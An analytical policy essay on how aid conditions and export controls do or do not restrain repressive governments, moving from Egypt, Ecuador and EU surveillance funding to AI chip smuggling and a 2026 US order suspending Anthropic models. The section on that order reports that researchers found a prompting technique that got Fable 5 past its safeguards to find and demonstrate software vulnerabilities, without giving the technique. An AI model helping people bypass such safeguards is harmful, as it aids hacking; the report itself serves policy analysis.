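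The United States has given Egypt about $1.3 billion in military aid in most years since 1987. In its budget for 2012, Congress made the money depend on progress towards democracy, but let the secretary of state waive the condition on national security grounds. Hillary Clinton used the waiver in March 2012, while an Egyptian court was trying employees of American pro-democracy organisations.

Egypt's army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, and the following month security forces killed more than 800 protesters in Cairo in a single day. That October the Obama administration suspended deliveries of fighter jets, helicopters, missiles and tank parts, in one of the most serious attempts to use US military aid to Egypt as leverage. President Obama lifted the suspension in March 2015 on national security grounds, although repression had not eased.

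Egypt had other sources of money and weapons. Within days of the coup, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates promised it $12 billion, roughly nine times the annual American military aid. Egypt also agreed to buy 24 fighter jets from France six weeks before President Obama gave way. In the formula, *r* was high for both the money and the weapons.

The Biden administration tried smaller penalties. It withheld $130 million from each of two annual budgets and $85 million from the next, at most a tenth of each year's aid. Egypt released some political prisoners in those years, though human rights groups said new arrests outnumbered the releases. In September 2024, while Egypt was helping to mediate between Israel and Hamas, the administration let it have the full $1.3 billion. The administration waived the conditions on $225 million and decided that Egypt had made enough progress on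 political prisoners to receive another $95 million.

American officials had strategic reasons for each waiver, since they wanted to protect Egypt's peace with Israel and their warships use the Suez Canal. But Egypt learned from the repeated waivers that its strategic value would usually outweigh its human rights record. Egypt has no mutual defence treaty with the United States and usually votes against it at the UN, so Nielsen's two main measures of friendship would probably not have predicted this leniency. His data also leave out military aid. Strategic importance can evidently protect a government in ways that these measures don't cover.

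### Whether Chinese aid weakens Western conditions

Gulf money helped Egypt after one coup. China offers loans and grants to many more governments, generally without demands about how they treat their citizens. Recipients could refuse Western conditions and take Chinese money instead, or Western donors could relax theirs to keep their borrowers.

Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, examined whether aid from other donors led the World Bank to attach fewer conditions to its loans to 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013. He found that the loans came with 15 per cent fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in the Chinese aid a country received. Better-off borrowers that received aid from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates also got easier terms, but only until about 2000.

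The fall in World Bank conditions fits the idea that the Bank was competing for borrowers. According to *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* (Maroof 2020), Hernandez considered the opposite possibility, that extra loans from new donors would leave borrowers with too much debt and the Bank would respond by demanding more reforms.

Researchers disagree about whether Chinese aid leads the World Bank to relax its conditions. Clarke and Dolan (2020) found that it did not affect how strict they were. The disagreement is hard to settle because China doesn't lend at random. A country with newly discovered oil, for example, might attract Chinese loans but also be able to refuse the Bank's demands without them. Even if the Bank does relax its conditions, they mostly concern budgets, prices and public administration. Dropping a requirement to reform an electricity company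 doesn't necessarily make a government freer to jail journalists.

Li (2017) argues in *Does Conditionality Still Work?* that the relationship Dunning had found between Western aid and democracy in Africa weakened as Chinese assistance grew. Sceptics of conditionality would expect this, but the timing allows for other explanations. By the 2000s, many of the African governments most open to multiparty elections had already held them. After the attacks of September 2001, Western donors also wanted help against terrorism, which protected some autocrats much as anti-communism had once protected others.

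Chinese projects may affect repression even if they don't affect the conditions Western donors attach to aid. *China and the World Bank* (Gehring, Kaplan and Wong, 2019) compared Chinese and World Bank projects across African regions. Neither donor's aid increased outright conflict on average, but Chinese aid was associated with more government repression and greater acceptance of authoritarian norms, while World Bank aid was associated with stronger democratic values.

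A rival donor gives a recipient the most bargaining power when its offer is believable. A finance minister can always hint that Beijing will pay for a project, but Western officials may know that Chinese banks have doubts about it. Chinese lending to African governments peaked in 2016 and was far lower by 2023. A recipient may therefore have had more bargaining power ten years ago than it has today, at least where China was its only alternative.

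### Cutting aid without asking for anything

Since 2025, Western donors have withdrawn a great deal of aid for reasons unrelated to human rights in the recipient countries. In March 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said his government had cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, which closed that summer. Britain said in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence.

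No recipient could have avoided these cuts by treating its critics better, so they are not sanctions. They reduce leverage by shrinking *A*, the amount a government still has to lose. They also lower *k*, because a government that met every condition and still lost its aid has less reason to make sacrifices for the next donor, and other governments can draw the same conclusion.

The loss of leverage is probably smaller than the budget figures suggest. Much of USAID's money went to health and emergency relief, often through charities and contractors. Losing that kind of aid puts little pressure on the people in power.

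Aid for democracy and human rights was also worth little to repressive governments, but losing it may weaken conditionality more. Such aid pays for some of the local lawyers, journalists and monitors who tell donors what the police are doing. Without them, *d* falls, and people abroad are less likely to find out when a government breaks its promises. *Costly Signals?*, a study of US democracy aid from 1982 to 2013, argues that sudden withdrawals of this aid lead recipient governments to repress their citizens and civil society groups. This may be partly because those governments infer that Washington cares less about their conduct.

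European donors could try to gain influence by replacing the American money. But voters limit how much European governments can increase aid for this purpose, according to *Filling the Void*, a study of public opinion in Germany and Austria. The Brussels think tank Bruegel says the European Commission's plan for EU aid from 2028 to 2034 also puts less emphasis on poverty. At least 90 per cent of the spending would have to qualify as development aid, down from 93 per cent now, and the plan would allow spending on stabilising the EU's neighbourhood and on geopolitical partnerships.

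A more strategic aid budget could go to governments that value it highly, which would raise *A*. But a donor that pays for cooperation on borders or minerals risks losing that cooperation if it stops paying. Western donors in Africa also had something to lose by stopping aid during the Cold War. To make a human rights condition believable, a donor would have to say in advance which payments it would stop even if it lost the partner's cooperation, and then stop them the first time a partner broke the condition.

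## Aid that restricts surveillance purchases and aid that pays for them

In January 2021, six days before President Trump left office, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which finances projects in poorer countries, signed an agreement to help Ecuador pay off Chinese debt. In return, Ecuador would keep Chinese companies out of its telecoms networks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Officials hoped other countries would copy the agreement.

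### Ecuador chose Nokia and kept borrowing from China

Neither government published the agreement at the time, and accounts of it differ. The Financial Times put the sum at up to $3.5 billion and, in a passage quoted in The China Project's *China curtailed loans to Latin America in 2020*, called joining the Clean Network "one of the main conditions". The Clean Network was a State Department initiative to keep Chinese suppliers out of mobile networks. DFC's announcement, carried in BNamericas' *DFC and Ecuador Sign Framework Agreement to Support Development, Private Sector Investment*, gave a figure of up to $2.8 billion and said the agency would have to approve each project separately. Ecuador's finance minister, Mauricio Pozo, said in Primicias' *Red limpia ¿Red sucia?* that the agreement contained no restrictions and named nobody.

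They could all be right. Ecuador had joined the Clean Network in November 2020, two months before the signing, so American officials may have made membership an unwritten condition of the deal. But an unwritten condition is hard to enforce. So is the framework itself, which Devex's *US DFC looks to balance foreign policy and development mandates* describes as non-binding and without specific loans. The Center for Global Development asked at the time how DFC could hold Ecuador to its promises, with an election approaching there and a new administration about to take over in Washington.

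Ecuador also stood to lose less by breaking a promise than the large sums suggest. A loan has to be repaid, so most of its value is in the lower interest rate. DFC was to charge 2.48 per cent, while Ecuador paid an average of 7.3 per cent on its debt. At those rates, even the full $3.5 billion would have saved Ecuador only about $170 million a year. To repay the loan, Ecuador was to sell or lease out state assets, such as the antennas of its state telephone company, CNT. Much of the money would have gone to Chinese lenders, repaying them early and in full a few months after Ecuador's bondholders had accepted a 9 per cent loss.

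Six weeks after the signing, Nokia (2021) announced that CNT had chosen it to build Ecuador's first 5G network. Huawei had already run 5G tests there and approached the government about the project. Capacity's *Nokia and CNT launch Ecuador's first 5G network* (2025) reports that the network began commercial service in October 2025, with 188 sites.

CNT did what Washington wanted, but the loan offer may not have been the reason. Telephone companies usually take longer than six weeks to choose a network supplier, so CNT had probably been considering Nokia before January. Its choice could have been an ordinary commercial one or a result of the Clean Network commitment. CNT is also only one of Ecuador's operators, and a ban on Chinese suppliers would have had to cover the private ones too.

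It is unclear whether Ecuador received a loan under the framework. Nearly two years later, Rubio (2022), then a senator, was still urging DFC to find projects in Ecuador and reminding it of the $2.8 billion. Ecuador meanwhile kept doing business with China. Its parliament ratified a free trade agreement with China in February 2024, according to BRI Monitor (2024). Fundación Andrés Bello (2025) reports a new Chinese credit line of $600 million and a $400 million agreement for a Chinese company to run a hydroelectric plant.

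### Excluding a company and protecting citizens

Choosing Nokia instead of Huawei may make it harder for Chinese intelligence to listen to Ecuadorians' calls. An adviser to the Ecuadorian government made roughly this argument when he warned that Chinese technology could be used for espionage. But the choice does much less to protect Ecuadorians from their own police, who can usually access calls no matter which company built the network, as police in Bahrain did with technology from Nokia Siemens.

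The reported ban applied to telephone networks. Ecuador already had ECU 911, a national system of several thousand police cameras. Huawei and a Chinese state company had built it starting in 2011, partly with Chinese loans. No reported term of the American deal would have removed cameras or limited how the police used the footage.

The Leahy law bars the US government from assisting a foreign security unit if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. In practice the State Department applies this to torture, killings, rape and enforced disappearances, so a police unit that taps journalists' phones but does none of those things could keep receiving aid.

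A 2018 US law targets Chinese suppliers by barring federal agencies from spending grants or loans on telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, or on security cameras from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. The restriction applies only to US money, so a city can accept a US grant for its clinics and still buy Hikvision cameras from its own budget.

Congress may move further towards rewarding loyalty. The House committee's draft aid budget for 2027 would have officials consider whether a recipient helps the United States in "opposing foreign adversaries", how it cooperates on migration and how it votes at the UN, according to the committee's summary, reproduced in the Foundation for Middle East Peace's *FY27 NSRP Approps bill* (2026). A government could do well on the first criterion by dropping Huawei and still spy on its opposition with an Israeli product.

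Chinese lenders also influence the choice of supplier. In December 2018, the China Development Bank agreed to lend Ecuador $900 million, and AidData records that about a quarter of it was reserved for projects with approved contractors. A lender that approves the contractors can steer work to its own country's companies, though this loan was not for cameras. In the Philippine camera project, the Chinese loan and suppliers came as a package, which is convenient for a government that could not otherwise afford a network.

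A Chinese lender is unlikely to have included a clause protecting Filipino journalists from their own police, but outsiders can seldom check because Chinese loan contracts are usually confidential. It is also unclear how much such a clause would have changed. Philippine legislators' complaints drew promises about the data, and a foreign bank that wanted its loan repaid would have had less interest than the legislators in enforcing those promises.

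### European aid that paid for surveillance

Western donors have themselves provided surveillance equipment to governments with poor human rights records. In 2015 the EU set up an Emergency Trust Fund for Africa to reduce irregular migration. The fund worked in 26 countries and paid for boreholes and job training as well as border control.

Privacy International's *The EU Funds Surveillance Around the World* says an €11.5 million EU project for Niger's border included drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher (a fake phone mast). Another €5 million was for a centre in Sudan where governments in the region would share information about smugglers and migrants. Privacy International's *Surveillance Disclosures Show Urgent Need for Reforms to EU Aid Programmes* says Civipol, a French security company, used EU aid to develop biometric systems in West Africa.

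According to Computer Weekly, an EU agency also trained police from countries including Algeria, Jordan, Morocco and Turkey in hacking phones, collecting personal data from social media and using spyware. Much of this became public only because Privacy International filed ten requests for documents in 2019 and spent a year negotiating with EU bodies.

Lack of money is one of the few obstacles that slow governments down, and aid that pays for surveillance removes it. Pakistan had to wait for its firewall because it lacked the money, and Niger is far poorer. Niger's government might eventually have found another lender, but with European money it did not have to give up other spending to get an IMSI catcher.

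The EU's rules were also stricter for selling surveillance equipment than for funding it. A European company that wanted to sell Niger an IMSI catcher would have needed an export licence, and the licensing office would have had to consider human rights, but the European Commission had no specific legal duty to assess the human rights impact before it paid for one. Privacy International (2020) and its partners wrote in a letter to the Commission that Niger had no law regulating the use of such equipment.

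A donor can't choose who will control the equipment a few years later. Niger's army overthrew the elected president in July 2023. The EU suspended its security cooperation within days but could not take back what it had already delivered. In Sudan, the EU put the information centre on hold in June 2019, the month security forces killed more than a hundred protesters in Khartoum. A centre that depends on foreign staff and continuing payments is much easier to suspend than a wiretapping system that local police already know how to use.

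### What the Ombudsman and the auditors found

In October 2021, Privacy International and five other groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. Their *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries* asked the Ombudsman to confirm that these bodies must assess human rights risks before they transfer any surveillance capability. This was a shrewd request because the groups could support it with paperwork in Brussels, without proving what police in Niger had done with the equipment.

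The Commission replied that it considered human rights throughout a project. Its experts reviewed each proposal before a committee of donors approved it, and the Commission could suspend funding if a partner violated rights. It added that partner governments bore the main responsibility. The complainants objected that donors who supply the means of abuse share that responsibility.

In her November 2022 *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, European Ombudsman Emily O'Reilly largely sided with the complainants, finding that these steps did not ensure a proper assessment. Internal guidance told the experts that one session "should be sufficient", and the committee might have as little as five working days to study a proposal. The power to suspend funding came too late to prevent harm and seemed not to work for transfers of technology at all. O'Reilly proposed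 that every project plan include a separate human rights section with measures to reduce any risk.

The European Court of Auditors (2024) then examined what happened after approval, studying 16 of the fund's projects in detail and visiting five countries. The table combines its counts with the Ombudsman's.

| What the reviewers examined | Number | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the Ombudsman's staff reviewed | 20 | 3 plans named a concrete human rights risk and measures against it |
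| Reports on Commission visits to projects | 58 | 1 showed a check for harm to people's rights |
| Programme officers who said they had reported alleged violations | 10 | Headquarters had a record of 1 allegation |
| Projects that outside consultants checked | 130 | 121 had no human rights problem |

The consultants' result, 93 per cent without a problem, is the best evidence in the Commission's favour. But 45 per cent of the fund's money was for jobs and for making communities more resilient, and projects of that kind, such as boreholes, are unlikely to involve surveillance. A useful figure would cover only police and border projects. The auditors' sample included five plans with a higher risk because they involved border management, security or very unstable areas. Two of the five mentioned no human rights risk.

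### Conditions that the EU could have enforced

All the fund's financing agreements included a condition that allowed the EU to suspend a project if it formally identified a human rights violation. The auditors found no guidance on what would trigger a suspension, though the Commission did describe to them some situations in which it would suspend activities in Libya. They saw "clear indications" that one of these situations had occurred, but the Commission suspended nothing, arguing that its support was saving lives and relieving migrants' suffering.

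That is a serious argument for paying for medical care in a detention centre, but it is harder to accept for patrol vehicles. The auditors warned that some of the equipment could reach people it wasn't intended for. Under the Commission's plan for a border project in Libya, Italian officers were supposed to monitor how Libyans used the equipment, but the auditors saw too little evidence that they did.

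One project had a better condition in its contract, which made the delivery of equipment depend on respect for human rights. The donor could therefore withhold any remaining equipment if the recipient broke its commitment. The implementers added the clause partway through the project, and it did not apply to equipment they had already delivered. The auditors found a weaker version in one other project, but no such rule for security and border projects in general.

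A Tunisian project meant to strengthen the authorities' capacity for maritime surveillance and migration management moved in the opposite direction. After member states commented on the plan's human rights aspects, the Commission removed several passages, including one about helping border officers prevent rights violations. In 2020 it added €10 million to the budget for a surveillance system covering the whole Tunisian coast.

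Tunisia never got that system from the fund. The implementer cancelled the tender in 2023 because it could not finish the work before the fund expired, and the remaining €5 million became available for other equipment. A count based only on outcomes might wrongly record this as a donor withholding a surveillance capability.

### What changed afterwards

The other two inquiries went better for the EU. In November 2023 the Ombudsman dealt with the External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, whose civilian missions train and advise police abroad. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European External Action Service assesses the potential human rights risk*, the service's recommended checks could replace a full human rights assessment if they used a similar method. O'Reilly still found gaps in the service's guidelines, and wanted it to add data protection provisions and assess risks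 at every stage of an activity.

A month later, O'Reilly decided a complaint about Frontex, the EU border agency, which had trained Libyan coastal officers in subjects such as securing evidence from electronic devices. The complainants said that Frontex's risk assessment for the training had identified no possibility of abuse. O'Reilly was satisfied overall with the work of the agency's human rights officer, whose assessments recommended ways to reduce the risks. But the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) assessed* notes that the assessment procedure was confidential, so the public could not judge how Frontex applied it. She asked the agency to publish the procedure.

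In February 2024, EU foreign ministers approved a broader policy, which EEAS's *EU adopts due diligence policy to anchor human rights* describes as a framework for managing the human rights risks of support to foreign security forces. It covers the EU's military and civilian missions and, as the European Centre of Excellence for Civilian Crisis Management (2023) explains, the European Peace Facility, which funds military aid to partners. It does not cover development money, the source of most of the trust fund's budget, so a project like the one in Niger could still fall outside it.

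The Commission has responded more slowly. In October 2024 the Ombudsman criticised how the Commission was protecting human rights under a migration agreement with Tunisia. In its reply, the Commission said it was writing guidance for migration projects and would set up a formal procedure for human rights complaints, partly because of what the auditors had found. Both would address real faults, since almost three-quarters of the programme officers who answered the auditors' survey had received no guidance on where to send an allegation.

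The European Commission refused to publish even a summary of its risk assessment for Tunisia, and it keeps its partners' progress reports confidential. A secret standard is a poor deterrent, though there may be good diplomatic reasons for not publishing an unflattering assessment of a partner government. If Tunisian police don't know what would make the EU suspend its aid, they have little reason to avoid doing it, and Tunisian lawyers can't tell the EU when the police have done it.

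### Whether training and lawful systems improve policing

Donors have a reasonable case for funding these systems. Police in poor countries will eventually acquire phone interception and databases, and a seller like Geedge is unlikely to ask about warrants. A donor that pays for the system can also offer training and legal advice. Some systems also help the people recorded in them. A civil registry, for example, lets people prove who they are when they enrol a child in school or open a bank account.

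The Commission says its registry projects include a review of data protection law and staff training. But it told Privacy International that it could not require a partner to adopt laws that meet EU standards before receiving the database software. The trust fund also has no mandate to monitor how the government uses the tools after a project ends. So a government can take the database and ignore the legal advice, possibly without the donor ever finding out.

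The EU also funds the West African Police Information System, which Interpol manages. It helps police forces replace paper files with electronic records of crimes, suspects and fingerprints, and share them across borders. This could improve policing, because an officer in one country can learn that a suspect is wanted in another. If the system records every search, it could also expose an officer who misuses it to look up a neighbour or an opposition politician. Such a search might leave no trace with paper files, but it might also be harder, because the officer might have to travel to a provincial police station.

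Counting the databases installed or officers trained doesn't show which effect is larger. An auditor would need to sample the searches and check who made each one and whether it was related to a case. An EU donor could make access to the search records a condition of paying for the next stage. This would cost less than most of the equipment and give the donor evidence of how the police behaved.

Promises of training are hard to check. When the auditors asked for evidence of the human rights courses promised in the Libyan border project, they received one 30-minute presentation on drafting search-and-rescue procedures that had legal implications for human rights. It had been given to six senior officials in Rome in March 2023. The implementer said most of the training was practical and took place at sea. Libyan officers told the auditors they had received human rights training, but from other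 organisations. Training on international standards for land borders did not begin until 2023, five years after the project started.

None of these reviews compared how police or border guards treated people before and after receiving European equipment or training. O'Reilly said she was judging the Commission's checks, not whether it should have transferred the capabilities. The auditors also mostly examined procedures, so their work shows that the EU neglected its safeguards but not how much harm resulted.

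In December 2019, the Commission hired a consultancy to monitor its projects in Libya and, among other things, to assess how training had affected respect for human rights. The consultants produced 27 monthly reports between September 2020 and December 2022. The auditors thought the reports useful, but the Commission had no process for acting on them, and some of its staff knew too little about where the projects were to link them to the risks described. The Commission did not share the reports with the other donors or the organisations running the training.

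## What this record implies for controlling AI chips and models

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which blacklisted NSO Group and Sandvine, also decides which foreign companies may buy the most powerful American AI chips. In June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, used the same body of law to restrict two AI models. Chips and models have many more uses than spyware. A government can use the same model to answer letters about pensions or to sort intercepted messages, so licensing officers will find it harder to tell which sales are dangerous. But many of the practical problems are the same as with spyware, including rival sellers, middlemen, and products that keep working after the supplier has left.

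### Five products compared

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download and run. For export controls, hosted and published models are almost different products, so the table lists them separately. The ratings are from the point of view of a government trying to keep each product from one foreign buyer.

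| Product | Number of suppliers | Ease of copying | Visibility of transfer | Availability of substitutes | Supplier's power to cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware | Dozens, few of them first-rate | Medium | Low | Some, often worse | High |
| Facial recognition systems | Many | Medium | Medium | Many | Low |
| Advanced chips | Very few | Very low | Medium | Few, mostly weaker | High until delivery, then low |
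| AI models offered as a remote service | Few at the frontier | Low | High for the supplier, low for anyone else | Many for routine work, few at the frontier | Very high |
| AI models whose weights are public | Several | Very high | Very low | Many | None |

Spyware gets a medium rating for copying because anyone who obtains the attack code can reuse it, but only until Apple or Google fixes the flaw it exploits. Customers then need an attack that exploits a new flaw, which keeps them dependent on their supplier.

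Free face-matching programs are available online, and many companies sell complete systems. A passer-by can easily see a street camera but can't tell which software analyses its video. A city that runs the system on its own computers can keep using it after the supplier leaves.

A handful of American companies design the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them. Nvidia is the best known, but Broadcom is also large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of comparison. Copying a chip requires a factory full of machinery that the United States also controls. The main Chinese substitute comes from Huawei, which reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered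 about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI.

Chips are physical goods, so customs officers can in principle find them at the border. But a delivery record shows little about what the buyer does with them, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know this unless sellers have to identify their customers. A delivered chip also runs without its maker's permission. Nvidia can refuse repairs and software updates, which would eventually matter, but it wouldn't immediately stop a government from using the chips in a crackdown.

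Customers of a remote AI service receive the model's answers but never its weights. This makes the model difficult to copy, although a rival can train its own model on the answers and gain some of the same ability. The supplier can log every request and close an account in seconds, but it may not know who is really behind the account. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy the model by copying a file, and the developer can no longer cut off access.

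### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government order to suspend access by foreign nationals arrived on 12 June. The company shut off both models for everyone.

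The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This letter instead covered all foreign nationals, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic.

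The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the second provision, but it knew of no precedent for applying that provision to every foreigner regardless of country.

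Treating access as an export was also new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which implies that BIS didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the department's powers. The department's reading would also bring spyware sold as a remote service under export law.

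The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

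Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but it worked through the evidence with Amazon and the government, which had the original report and could check. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere, at least for the task that caused the alarm. Officials could reply that on 12 June they did not know how much further the bypass went, and Anthropic itself says that someone will probably find a general one eventually. That would justify a short suspension while experts investigated, but it is a weaker argument for cutting off users such as a Canadian office worker for eighteen days.

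The order worked much faster than any earlier surveillance control. Sandvine gave itself over a year to finish leaving the countries it had promised to leave, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 the same day. The order also cut off far more people than officials had asked for. Their letter concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the order might affect sales platforms and coding tools that sent requests to the models automatically, perhaps without their staff knowing.

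On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to do so, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

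The government got a change in the supplier's product and conduct within three weeks, which it never got from NSO Group. No public evidence shows whether any hacker did less during those weeks. The interruption may lead some customers to look for other suppliers later. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. Few customers will change supplier over an eighteen-day interruption, but a ministry planning a ten-year system has to consider the risk of another.

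A narrower order would have had fewer side effects. If the Commerce Department told a supplier to stop serving a named police force, the supplier could close that force's accounts without affecting other customers. The police might then regain access through a contractor, as chip buyers do.

### Chip rules since 2022

BIS issued the first broad controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022 (BIS 2023). A year later it tightened them and extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so that a Chinese company couldn't avoid the controls by taking delivery in Singapore. The rules became confusing in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS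 had to issue guidance clarifying that the older requirement for Chinese companies abroad still applied (Greenberg Traurig).

Meanwhile the government had made direct sales to China easier. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence to sell China a chip as good as Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay chips for American customers, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The exporter must also list anyone in China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely.

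These conditions are demanding, but how officials apply them matters as much as it did for European spyware licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had stopped shipping them, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

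The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on the official processing-performance scale, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

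BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers. The same rule abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Five months after the order against Anthropic, the United States had tighter rules on renting chips and no standing control like the Diffusion Rule's on exporting model weights.

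### Smuggled chips and the Nvidia hearing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. It gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million with 90 per cent confidence. Nobody has a count of the smuggled chips, so the paper uses two methods to estimate the total. The first adds up alleged diversions in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the likely number of black-market dealers in China by the amount each one sold. The middle estimates are about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

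The agreement is reassuring, but the methods share some of their evidence, and both depend heavily on guesses. The researchers assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of all diversion, but allowed for a range from a tenth to four-fifths. Known allegations alone come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from one case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through a front company. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds a clue from trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

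The second-largest case in Epoch AI's list involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections accounted for only about 86,000. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

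AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the law and that the chips leaked from "our customers' customers' customer". Computers often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempted inspections. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang had seen no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

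Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports.

Chip smuggling follows the same pattern as Intellexa and the Circles licences, with a legitimate-looking buyer in a permissive country and a supplier that says it can't see the final customer. Selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so most enforcement has to happen before they arrive. Still, the controls have hindered Chinese buyers. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and they arrive in unpredictable batches. In one quarter of 2026, Google's chip partner shipped three times as much computing power as was smuggled into China through 2025, according to Epoch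 AI's middle estimate.

### How long a denial lasts

A buyer short of chips can wait for better algorithms, which let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

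By current standards, 10²⁶ operations is a modest amount of computing. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100s can perform that many in a little over three months. China has far more chips than that, even without the smuggled ones. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights also started at 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed most of the year's Claude models if BIS had kept it.

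A rough formula gives the delay. Suppose that training a certain model takes *k* times as much computing as a developer has, and that better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of *g* each year. The developer can train an equally good model after

*T* = ln *k* / ln *g* years

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put *g*, the factor by which the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls each year, at about six. At that rate, a developer that lost a third of its computing power would need 1.5 times what it had left, and would catch up in under three months. A developer with a tenth of what it needed would take a little over 15 months.

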